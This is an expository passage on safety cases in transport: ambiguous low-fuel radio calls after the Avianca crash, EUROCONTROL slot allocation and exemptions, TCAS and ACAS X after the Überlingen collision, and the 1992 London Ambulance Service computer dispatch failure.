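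Approach control then offered to take the plane about 15 miles out before turning it back towards the runway, and asked whether that was fine with its fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much," and the engines began to fail six minutes later.

### What "priority" meant

The first officer never said "emergency", "MAYDAY" or "PAN-PAN" on the radio. Controllers told investigators that those were the words they would respond to immediately. They said they would do their utmost for a pilot who asked for "priority", but the word did not require a specific response. The two controllers at the regional centre thought they had met the request once the plane left the holding pattern.

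The crew had some reason to expect a stronger response to the word "priority". Boeing's bulletins advised 707 crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's own procedures used the same term. An Avianca captain testified that Boeing's training had given the airline's instructors the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. The American controllers' handbook defined priority as precedence by order of urgency or importance, which doesn't specify how urgent the matter is.

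The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew, for managing their fuel badly and failing to declare an emergency. It listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor and judged that the controllers had acted properly, given what they had heard. That judgement seems generous, because controllers had a duty to clear up any confusing message that might affect safety, and the one at the regional centre had heard the crew say they would run out of fuel. Within a month of the crash, the NTSB itself urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to brief every controller on the need to query ambiguous calls, and the FAA did so.

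### The standard words

MAYDAY signals distress, and PAN-PAN signals urgency, a less immediate danger. A pilot should say either one three times at the start of the call. Under the American rules of 1990, both counted as an emergency, and the controller had to find out enough to handle it, give the greatest possible assistance and forward the information to the other units concerned. Either signal from the first officer would therefore have obliged each controller to tell the next one about the fuel.

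Using a code word guaranteed help, but a controller could also decide without hearing one that an emergency existed, and then had the same duties. No controller did so on the night of the crash.

Pilots could also report "minimum fuel", which Avianca's route manual described as an advisory that any undue delay could lead to an emergency. The manual warned that the term did not imply a need for priority. A crew that wanted to convey more urgency but was reluctant to declare an emergency had no standard term to use.

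In 2012 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, tied pilots' low-fuel calls to a calculation. Each flight must carry a final reserve, which for a jet is enough fuel to hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet. The pilot compares the fuel that will remain at landing with this reserve.

| Call | Meaning | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
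| MAYDAY | Serious and imminent danger; the flight needs help immediately | Give it priority over other traffic and all possible assistance |
| MAYDAY FUEL | The plane will land with less than its final reserve | The same as for MAYDAY |
| PAN-PAN | A safety problem that does not need immediate help | Assist, and put its calls ahead of all but distress calls |
| MINIMUM FUEL | The crew have committed to an airport, and any further delay may mean landing with less than the final reserve | Tell the pilot what delay to expect |

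Avianca's engines began to fail about 46 minutes after the crew said they could not reach Boston. If the plane had roughly 46 minutes of fuel left at that point, the 2012 rule would have required a MAYDAY FUEL call unless the crew expected to land within 16 minutes. Their approach took 37 minutes, so a "minimum fuel" call would already have been too weak.

The threshold may also make pilots less afraid to declare an emergency. During the investigation, some people asked whether pilots said "priority" instead to avoid a written report or a penalty. FAA officials confirmed that declaring an emergency required a report but said that no pilot would face unwarranted action for doing so. The ICAO rule requires pilots below the threshold to declare, so declaring is no longer an admission of poor judgement.

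The rule still depends on the crew calculating their fuel. The NTSB found no sign that Avianca's crew had worked out how much fuel they should have when they began the approach. Code words also can't settle whether a pilot should obey a controller or an onboard system when the two give opposite instructions, as happened over Überlingen in 2002.

### Departure slots in Europe

A plane that waits at its departure airport does not burn the fuel it needs for landing. On the day of the Avianca crash, American flow managers were delaying flights to Kennedy on the ground, but the NTSB found that inadequate flow management had contributed to the accident. In Europe, the Network Manager, a unit of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL, manages traffic flow across 43 states, from Iceland to Armenia.

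EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes what happens when too many flights plan to enter a piece of airspace or land at an airport. The Network Manager consults the local controllers and sets a "regulation", a limit on how many flights may enter per hour. A program called CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) then turns the limit into a list of slots. For example, a limit of 28 flights an hour over four hours gives 112 slots, about two minutes apart.

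A flight plan counts as a request for a slot, so airlines do not apply separately. CASA assigns each flight a provisional slot at the congested location and works back from it to a take-off time. Two hours before the plane is due to leave its stand, CASA sends that time to the airline and the control tower. The plane may normally take off from five minutes before that time to ten minutes after it. CASA also checks every minute whether it can offer a flight an earlier slot.

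Gasparin (2025) describes the basic policy as "first planned, first served". The order depends on each flight's planned arrival time at the crowded place, not on when the airline filed the plan. Suppose a sector of airspace can accept one flight every five minutes, and four flights are due to enter.

| Flight | Planned entry | Slot in planned order | Delay (min) | Slot if D is exempt | Delay (min) |
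|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 | 10:00 | 0 |
| B | 10:01 | 10:05 | 4 | 10:10 | 9 |
| C | 10:02 | 10:10 | 8 | 10:15 | 13 |
| D | 10:05 | 10:15 | 10 | 10:05 | 0 |

The total delay is 22 minutes either way, because reordering the same four flights within the same four slots only moves delay from one flight to another. An optimiser that minimised total delay in this sector would rank both orders equally. The planned order follows the social norm of queueing, and the exemption for D is an exception to that norm.

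The order in which flights get slots can affect total delay when flights cross several crowded areas, because the longest delay a flight gets from any one regulation also applies in all the others. CASA's current algorithm aims to minimise delay across the whole network, and each flight has a "priority factor" that can move it ahead of its place in the basic order. If two flights compete for the same slot, the one with the higher factor gets it. The manual's annex on slot allocation gives no formula for the factor, so an airline cannot use the annex to work out why another flight went first.

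A queue based on planned times also depends on operators keeping those times accurate. AirNav Ireland's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management* (2026) requires operators to report any change of more than 15 minutes in the time a plane leaves its stand, even if the flight has no slot.

### Which flights are exempt

An operator marks a special flight with a code after the letters "STS/" in its flight plan. Under the rules of Belgium's air traffic control provider, skeyes (*ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*), only four of these codes exempt a flight automatically.

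| Code | Type of flight | Exempt from slots? |
|---|---|---|
| MEDEVAC | Evacuation of a patient whose life is in danger | Automatically |
| SAR | Search and rescue | Automatically |
| FFR | Firefighting | Automatically |
| HEAD | Head of state | Automatically |
| ATFMX | Any flight that the national authority has approved | With prior approval |
| HOSP, HUM, STATE | Other medical flights; humanitarian flights; military, customs and police flights | Not by the code alone |

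Most of the automatic codes describe work in which an hour's delay could lead to deaths. HEAD is different because it gives a president flying to a summit the same treatment as a patient being flown to surgery. Security may justify some of that, but the list is still based on rank as well as urgency.

ATFMX is the code for cases that no other code on the list covers. In Spain, ENAIRE's *Departure (ATFM) slot exemption* provides a request form for medical and humanitarian flights. In January 2021 a European crisis group extended the use of such exemptions to critical flights carrying COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine flights had no code of their own, but ATFMX made a new code or a software change unnecessary. Airlines and authorities knew about those flights in advance, whereas an operator with an unusual case at midnight needs an official who is available to approve it at that hour.

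### What an exemption costs the others

In the example, D saves ten minutes, and B and C lose five each. In a longer queue, the loss per flight is smaller relative to the time saved. If a medical flight would have waited behind 30 others at 28 flights an hour, the exemption saves it about 64 minutes and delays each of the others by about two. Few passengers would object to a two-minute delay, but it may matter to a crew close to the end of their permitted hours.

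Once CASA has issued a slot, another flight cannot normally take it. A medical flight that files half an hour before departure presumably has to share a slot, so the sector briefly receives more traffic than its limit allows. CASA has rules for this, which *An Innovative Safety-neutral Slot Overloading Technique to Improve Airspace Capacity Utilisation* (Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba, 2019) calls slot overloading and compensation. Other airlines may then lose little time, while the controllers take on extra work.

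Exemptions do little harm only while they are rare. The Network Manager must notify a state whose exemptions exceed 0.6 percent of its annual departures. It reports the totals each quarter, broken down by code, and gives the state a list of the flights. The state has to investigate and, where EU law applies, report to the European Commission.

Under the 0.6 percent threshold, a country with 500,000 departures a year could have 3,000 exempt flights, about eight a day, before it received a notice. The threshold would catch a state that handed out exemptions freely, but not an operator that occasionally labelled a routine transfer MEDEVAC. To find that operator, someone would have to compare individual flights with hospital records. The state also investigates exemptions that its own authority may have approved. The procedure counts exempt flights but not the minutes of delay they cause other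 flights, so it cannot show whether 0.6 percent is a sensible limit.

### Cases that fit no code

A delay can make a flight urgent even when nobody needs rescuing. If it pushes a crew past their legal working hours, the airline may have to cancel the flight, and a plane that arrives after an airport's night curfew may have to land elsewhere. EUROCONTROL runs a telephone hotline for such flights and for special medical flights. The person who answers can weigh facts that no code covers, but can handle only a limited number of calls.

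Airlines can also mark a flight as critical for their own reasons. EUROCONTROL's *All Together Now 3.0* (2022), a guide for that summer's traffic, let airlines choose which flights to mark. The mark highlighted the request in magenta in the help desk's queue, where a person could deal with it, but did not exempt the flight. A cap on use would be unsuitable for MAYDAY calls, but it could keep this mark meaningful if airlines overused it. Nobody would have to check each claim, because an airline that wasted its marks would have none left for a flight that needed one.

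Control towers have a limited override for planes that develop a problem while taxiing. The tower controller can send a message that extends the plane's slot by ten minutes without involving anyone at the Network Manager. CASA grants the extension only if it finds a free slot within the next 20 minutes, and allows each airport at most three in any hour. After that, the plane gets the first slot available.

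All these routes work best for operators who know about them. A large airline has staff who deal with slots all day, but a small air ambulance company might enter HOSP, which sounds right for a patient transfer, and wait in the queue when MEDEVAC or an approved ATFMX would have exempted the flight. Avianca's first officer made much the same mistake when he used the word "priority". The 1990 remedy would also suit the slot system. When a flight plan contains HOSP or HUM and no exemption, the software could prompt the operator to say whether the flight can wait.

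## Collision avoidance in aircraft and the Überlingen collision

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radio. As a separate backup, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its instructions can contradict the controller's, as happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. One crew followed the controller, the other followed TCAS, and the two planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

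### Matching instructions

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing and altitude. Every second it recalculates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest. It works without ground equipment and has no information about what a controller has ordered.

At cruising altitude, TCAS gives its first warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This is a traffic advisory, a voice saying "traffic, traffic". Pilots should look for the other plane but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot then switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

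*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS selects a climb or a descent. TCAS models a standard version of each, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and selects whichever gives more separation. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages that bar one aircraft from climbing or the other from descending. If the units select incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its direction.

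Suppose two planes are at the same altitude and 30 seconds from colliding when their pilots react. A plane climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute moves 25 feet per second, so its altitude changes by 750 feet in that time, ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate.

| What the pilots do | Vertical separation when they meet |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1,500 feet |
| One follows TCAS, the other stays level | 750 feet |
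| One follows TCAS, the other does the opposite | 0 feet |

A pilot who ignores the collision avoidance system's instruction halves the margin between the two aircraft, and one who does the opposite removes it, because both aircraft then climb or both descend.

### The last minute

The fullest account of the collision is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet on a dark night, on courses that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

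| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 62 | The Boeing's copilot hands over the controls to go to the toilet |
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The order ends and the Tupolev's nose goes down; TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
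| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev says that TCAS "says climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and expected to have to avoid it. Before the controller had finished speaking, an instructor, who was the pilot in command, told the pilot at the controls to descend. A spare copilot in a rear seat, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out the "climb" instruction. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," and the controller then interrupted the discussion with a second order.

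The controller also told the crew that the other plane was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. BFU concluded that the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. It thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent.

The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls, correctly followed the TCAS instruction to descend. He could not report the descent at first because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. He and the returning copilot then began reporting it at the same time, and the controller did not take in the message.

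The controller's order and the TCAS instructions would each probably have prevented the collision alone. The planes collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so the controller's order would have left roughly that much space between them if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS instructions would have left at least as much if the Tupolev had stayed level or climbed.

### Why TCAS did not change its mind

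TCAS can reverse an advisory during an encounter. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the planes would have missed each other if it had instructed the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending.

The version on board allowed a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The planes also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction, and the reversal had to improve the predicted miss distance. The BFU found that the conditions were not met. The planes were descending at nearly the same rate, and eight seconds before impact they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. The instruction to the Boeing to descend faster reduced the gap.

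The designers had set these conditions to avoid frequent reversals, which could make pilots distrust the system. The conditions were reasonable for ordinary encounters, but they blocked a reversal when two planes descended together. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle this situation.

### The control centre

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes before the collision. Staff had done this for years when traffic was light, and managers tolerated it. The remaining controller was working at two desks with separate radio frequencies, one for the two planes that collided and the other for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

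Technicians were also reorganising the airspace sectors in the computer system, so the radar was running in a fallback mode. This mode disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. His screen did not show that the alert was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it.

The same work had shut off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup line had a fault. The controller lost time trying to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers at the German centre in Karlsruhe, where an alert had gone off more than two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone.

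The controller needed to order the descent 103 seconds before the collision to keep the planes properly separated, but he gave the order a minute late. He then saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not show clearly until eight seconds before impact. The BFU criticised his wording, since "expedite" did not convey that the planes were already too close.

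According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

### What the manuals said about precedence

The documents in force in 2002 gave pilots no consistent answer.

| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| ICAO's operating procedures | Pilots keep "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict; contradictory orders are not mentioned |
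| ICAO's technical annex | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that contradicts a clearance, except in an emergency |
| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out and obeying controllers matter most; a "climb" advisory is a recommendation; manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited |
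| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots must respond at once and never in the opposite direction |
| European authorities' training leaflet | Pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller |

The European leaflet addressed the problem directly, but it was not binding on either airline. The Tupolev's crew could find support in their manual for following the controller, although the manual also prohibited them from continuing to descend. They had passed a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. TCAS was not compulsory inside Russia, so they had little experience of flying with it.

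The BFU named the controller's late order and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It treated the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich as underlying causes. This seems fairer than blaming the crew alone, because pilots obey controllers on every flight.

### The rule adopted afterwards

In October 2002, three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary order before, during or after it. ICAO has since given resolution advisories precedence over controllers' orders. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that American crews had already been trained to put TCAS first.

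TCAS has better information than the controller for the last half-minute, although the controller may know more about the traffic as a whole. TCAS updates every second and reaches both crews almost simultaneously, whereas the first spoken order to the Tupolev took nearly eight seconds. Most importantly, the two TCAS units have already coordinated their manoeuvres, so a pilot who follows a different instruction, even a sensible one, departs from a plan the other pilot is carrying out.

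The rule works only if pilots follow it without stopping to judge which instruction is better. Each crew can then rely on the other to carry out its half of the avoidance manoeuvre.

The pilot may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev's manual, for example, ranked a ground proximity warning above TCAS, since descending to avoid another plane could fly the aircraft into the ground.

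Controllers also have to let pilots follow TCAS. Even before the collision, ICAO's procedures forbade controllers to alter a plane's flight path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. From then on, the controller was no longer responsible for separating that plane from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. When TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the pilot returns to the assigned altitude and reports this. The controller becomes responsible for separation again when they acknowledge the report.

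The rule for controllers had no effect in Zurich because the controller never took in the report. BFU therefore recommended that TCAS send its advisories automatically to the ground. This would help controllers avoid contradicting the advisories, though on that night the controller gave the first order before TCAS had issued any.

### ACAS X: a table of decisions

TCAS chooses its advisories with a large set of handwritten rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers computed by optimisation. Lincoln Laboratory, the Massachusetts research centre where Kochenderfer and colleagues worked, helped develop both.

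The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. Like the learned signal controllers, it uses states and actions, but it has penalties for undesirable events instead of rewards. A state includes the planes' relative altitude, their climb rates and the time left before a possible collision. The actions are the available advisories, including no advisory. The model gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the action, so the program does not need a history of the encounter. A realistic model may need up to 10 million states.

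The program works backwards from the moment of possible collision. In the final second, it gives a high penalty to the state in which the planes meet. For each state one second earlier, it calculates the expected penalty of each action by averaging the penalties of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adding the penalty for the action itself. It stores the action with the lowest expected penalty and moves back another second. This technique, called dynamic programming, takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state every second and looks up the best action in the table.

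*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, calls this machine learning. But unlike the learned traffic signal controllers, ACAS X does not discover its policy by trial and error. Engineers specify the model and the costs, and the table stays fixed until they replace it.

### What the costs do

Near-collisions carry a large penalty, and issuing an advisory carries a small one. There are also penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

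In this example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of A. Alerting now leaves a 0.05 percent chance of a near-collision, which adds 5 to the expected penalty. If the system waits, the planes have a 70 percent chance of drifting safely apart and needing no alert. Otherwise it has to alert late, with a 0.4 percent chance of a near-collision, which adds 40 to the expected penalty in that case.

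cost of alerting now = A + 5

cost of waiting = 0.3 × (A + 40)

| Cost of an alert (A) | Alert now | Wait | Decision | Chance of near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 13.5 | Alert now | 0.05% |
| 20 | 25 | 18 | Wait | 0.12% |

Raising the penalty for an alert from 5 to 20 prevents most of these alerts but more than doubles the risk in this situation. The real system also waits in some cases. When two planes are at nearly the same altitude, a short delay can show which will end up higher and prevent an advisory that TCAS would later have to reverse. This surprised engineers with years of experience on TCAS.

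A penalty for reversals discourages them without forbidding them. Suppose that a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000, and that the chance of one is 20 percent if the aircraft continues to descend and 2 percent if it reverses to a climb. The expected penalties are 2,000 and 200, so the climb is still much better after adding a reversal penalty of 50. TCAS at Überlingen allowed a reversal only if a fixed 100-foot condition was met, however great the danger. A penalty handles that case better, but only if the model allows for pilots who do the opposite of their instructions. Otherwise, it will underestimate the danger of continuing to descend.

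### Costs added in flight

Some exceptions depend on facts that the table leaves out, such as height above the ground. A descent that is safe at 36,000 feet may be fatal at 500. TCAS uses fixed cut-offs for height. According to the Tupolev's manual, below 1,450 feet it gives no instruction to descend faster, and during a descent it stops giving climb or descend advisories below 900 feet.

ACAS X adds further costs, known as online costs, while the plane is flying. The unit looks up the cost of each advisory in the table, then adds a penalty to any that are unsuitable in the circumstances. If "descend" costs 40 in the table and "climb" costs 60, the system normally chooses "descend". Near the ground, a penalty of 10,000 on "descend" makes it choose "climb". A similar penalty can rule out a direction that the other plane's unit has already chosen.

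This keeps the table small, since adding ten height bands to the states would make it roughly ten times as large. But the optimisation did not allow for the penalties. Waiting may score well in the table because the calculation treats a descent as still available in five seconds, when the plane will by then be too low. Designers have to look for such cases in testing.

### Alerts that pilots will accept

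A rule that pilots must always follow TCAS advisories is hard to sustain if most of them seem unnecessary. In more than four years of American monitoring data, summarised by Kochenderfer and colleagues, most advisories came during normal and safe operations. About half occurred when pilots were keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight.

The ACAS X team tuned the system in six rounds. In each, they tested it on recorded encounters, simulated ones and deliberately difficult cases, and experts then chose what to improve. The recordings covered more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. The team wanted fewer reversals, fewer manoeuvres that crossed the other plane's altitude, and advisories close to what the pilot was already doing. In one encounter, TCAS ordered a descent through the other plane's altitude and then reversed to a climb, while ACAS X issued only "do not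 descend".

| Simulated encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 500-foot vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned 1,000-foot vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Overall, ACAS X reduced the alert rate by 40 percent. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where planes routinely fly close together on purpose, because the optimisation model did not include these approaches.

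ACAS X also made the simulated encounters safer. With TCAS, the probability of a near-collision was 8.96 percent of what it would have been with no system. With ACAS X it was 4.80 percent, a reduction of about 46 percent. The article claims a 54 percent improvement in safety, but 54 percent appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remains with ACAS X.

These results come from the system's own developers, and simulation is hard to avoid because mid-air collisions are so rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours. A flight test can show whether the equipment works and whether pilots find the alerts acceptable, but it cannot measure a rate that low. The FAA planned the first flight test for 2013 and intended to run the new logic on existing TCAS hardware, against planes with and without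 TCAS.

Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a specification for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. Other versions cover drones and helicopters. Replacement will be gradual, since TCAS was on more than 25,000 aircraft by 2007, according to the summary of *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. ACAS Xa therefore uses the same coordination messages as TCAS, so that aircraft with either system can coordinate manoeuvres with each other.

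### How far the precedent reaches

The Überlingen collision strongly supports letting a machine's instruction prevail over a person's, but only under unusual conditions. TCAS only has to prevent a collision within the next minute by changing altitude. It does not have to rank flights by urgency or by how much their delays matter. A controller who disagrees with it has no time to find out why, and a compromise between "climb" and "descend" would leave the planes at their current altitudes.

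The argument is weaker when only one aircraft has TCAS. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot coordinate with one that has a transponder but no TCAS. Airliners carry a single unit, and the rules in 2002 let them fly for up to ten days after it failed. Pilots and controllers therefore still have to keep planes apart without TCAS.

Most overrides in transport allow more time than those in aircraft collision avoidance, and affect only one party's plan. An ambulance dispatcher who doubts a computer's recommendation can usually telephone the crew, and no other ambulance is following instructions that depend on that recommendation.

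## The London ambulance dispatch failure of 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched fully to a new computer system, and its dispatchers largely lost the option of checking with the crew. The service covered about 600 square miles and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. That day, the average time callers waited for an answer peaked at about ten minutes. The service returned to a partly manual system the next afternoon.

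The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). It concluded that the computer did not break down on those two days and, overall, did what its designers intended. But the design needed almost perfect information about every ambulance, and the service had just removed the arrangements that let staff correct mistakes.

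### Paper and local knowledge

Under the old system, a call taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the location in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using radio reports and the notes in an "activation box" for each vehicle. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or gave the instruction to a radio operator. The national standard allowed three minutes for the whole process.

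This was slow, and spotting duplicates depended on memory. When a caller rang back to ask where the ambulance was, the call taker often had to walk to the allocator to find out. But people could correct bad information at every step. Allocators had a sense of where their vehicles were likely to be, and a station could send a different crew from the one the allocator had in mind. Managers considered the stations' discretion outdated and expected an impartial computer to end it.

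### The nearest ambulance

In the new system, the call taker typed in the details and the software found the address. Equipment in each ambulance reported its position by radio, and the crew pressed buttons on a terminal to report their status, such as whether they were free. The software then proposed the nearest suitable ambulance. If it could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the crew a data message. In simple cases, this happened less than a minute after the call. Only the remaining calls went to an allocator.

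The 11-minute rule used distance to select calls for human review, although bad data was the greater risk. If the computer placed an ambulance four minutes away when it was 20 minutes away, the proposal passed the test without an allocator looking at it.

Minimising distance was also an incomplete objective. The software ignored which station an ambulance came from, so crews drifted into districts they did not know and had further to travel home at the end of a shift. In Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, an MP describes an 18-year-old who died of an asthma attack that July, before the full launch. An ambulance set out within a reasonable time but could not find the address. The MP said that no local ambulance was available and the crew did not know the area.

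The service had been introducing parts of the system since January, so its staff had seen how imperfect the data was. An error in a formula made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Overloaded radio channels delayed status reports at shift changes. When a crew took a different vehicle from the one allocated, the computer raised an exception message, an alert that someone had to resolve by hand.

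Even a small error rate matters when a service handles 1,450 emergency calls a day. Suppose a crew reports three changes of status on each job, and each report gets through 95 percent of the time. All three would arrive on only 86 percent of jobs (0.95³). On about 200 jobs a day, the computer would show the wrong status for the crew at some point.

Managers went ahead because they were under pressure to speed up a slow service. London reached 64 percent of emergencies within 14 minutes, compared with 97.4 percent in Greater Manchester. Managers saw the computer as the main remedy and set a deadline of January 1992. This left the suppliers about six months for work that normally took 18, according to the project group's own minutes. When the full system started in October, it had 81 known faults, including two in the service's category for severe loss of service.

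### The control room

The software itself did not change on 26 October. The service changed the way people worked with it.

| Before the launch | From 26 October |
|---|---|
| Printed copies of calls, and activation boxes | Screens only |
| An allocator for each division, working with a radio operator and a dispatcher | Allocators separated from radio operators and from the staff who resolved exceptions |
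| Three divisions | All of London as one area |
| Allocators could override the computer's proposal | Staff used only ambulances that the computer proposed |
| Allocators chose the ambulance | Some call takers could send one that was less than 11 minutes away |

In the old layout, an allocator who doubted a vehicle's position could ask the radio operator she worked with, correct the record and choose another ambulance. In the new layout, staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues who had helped them solve such problems. An allocator covering the whole city was also far less likely to notice that the screen showed a vehicle in the wrong place. Allocators still handled the calls that failed the 11-minute test, but they had lost most of the independent information they needed to tell when the computer was wrong.

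### How the errors fed on each other

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, calls were few and staff could keep up with the errors. As calls increased, the computer had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles. It sent ambulances that were not the nearest, or several to the same incident, which left fewer for the next call. It then had to search further away, so each proposal took longer to calculate.

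A vehicle's status was supposed to go from amber to red to green on each job. If the computer missed part of that sequence, it put the call back on the list awaiting attention, even though an ambulance had already been allocated. It also produced exception messages, and unresolved messages generated more. The software did not rank these messages by importance. New entries pushed older ones off the top of the screen, and the growing lists slowed the system. At one stage, staff cleared the exception queue to make the computer faster, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

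Patients who were still waiting rang again. The software did not recognise every duplicate call, and the extra calls kept other callers from getting through. Crews arrived late and faced angry members of the public. The inquiry team thought the crews' frustration might have led some to press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which would have made the data even worse.

Attempts to cope made some of these problems worse. When an allocator selected a vehicle on the screen to check it, nobody else could allocate it. Managers had also told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum because voice traffic had been blocking data messages. This let more data messages through, but without the conversations nobody corrected the wrong allocations.

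A simple model shows why the quiet start was misleading. Let a be the number of new exception messages per hour, c the number staff can clear, Q the number waiting, and g the number of further messages that each waiting one produces per hour. Then

change in Q per hour = a + gQ − c

Suppose new problems produce 40 messages an hour (a), staff can clear 60 an hour (c), and each waiting message generates another 0.5 an hour (g). The real rates are unknown. At these rates, a queue of 30 shrinks by 5 an hour, but a queue of 60 grows by 10. The tipping point is (c − a)/g, or 40 messages. Above that, the queue keeps growing even though staff can clear messages faster than new problems arise. As the London system slowed down, c fell, which lowered the tipping point. Staffing for the average number of exceptions is therefore not enough, as robotaxi companies found in 2025 when requests from vehicles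 overloaded their remote staff.

### Calls and staffing

Two days after the launch, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament of a "dramatic increase in calls". The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients than October's daily average on both days. Had repeat calls stayed at their usual level, the number of calls would have been only 6 percent above average, so most of the apparent surge came from repeat calls caused by the failure. Bottomley acknowledged in February that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

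The service had too few people answering the telephone. About 200 of its 2,700 staff were control assistants, and roughly a third of those worked on non-emergency transport. After the failure it began adding 16 call takers, and by February the average answering time was six seconds. More call takers would have shortened callers' waits in October, but they could not have supplied the ambulance locations that the computer lacked.

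Managers repeatedly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and considered it one of many causes. Radio black spots, faulty equipment and incomplete training could also have caused the missing reports.

### The fault of 4 November

From the afternoon of 27 October, call takers still used the computer to record calls and find addresses, but it printed the details on paper. Staff contacted the station nearest the incident to decide which ambulance to send, then sent the instruction through the computer. They could clear up misunderstandings by radio. This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week.

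Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and then froze. Restarting the workstations did not help. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they had not missed any calls, and switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls come in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

The cause was a piece of code that a programmer had accidentally left in about three weeks earlier. Each time an ambulance was sent out, the code used a little of the server's memory and never released it. This fault was unrelated to exception messages. At the usual rate, the service would receive about 30,000 emergency calls in three weeks, so a test lasting a few hours would probably have missed the fault.

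A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up for the paperless system. The service had gone back to using printers, which it had added in January as a stopgap, and this arrangement had no automatic backup. Nobody had tested what would happen to it if the server failed. The backup might have worked if the paperless system had crashed in October, but there is no record that anyone tested that either.

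### Claims about deaths

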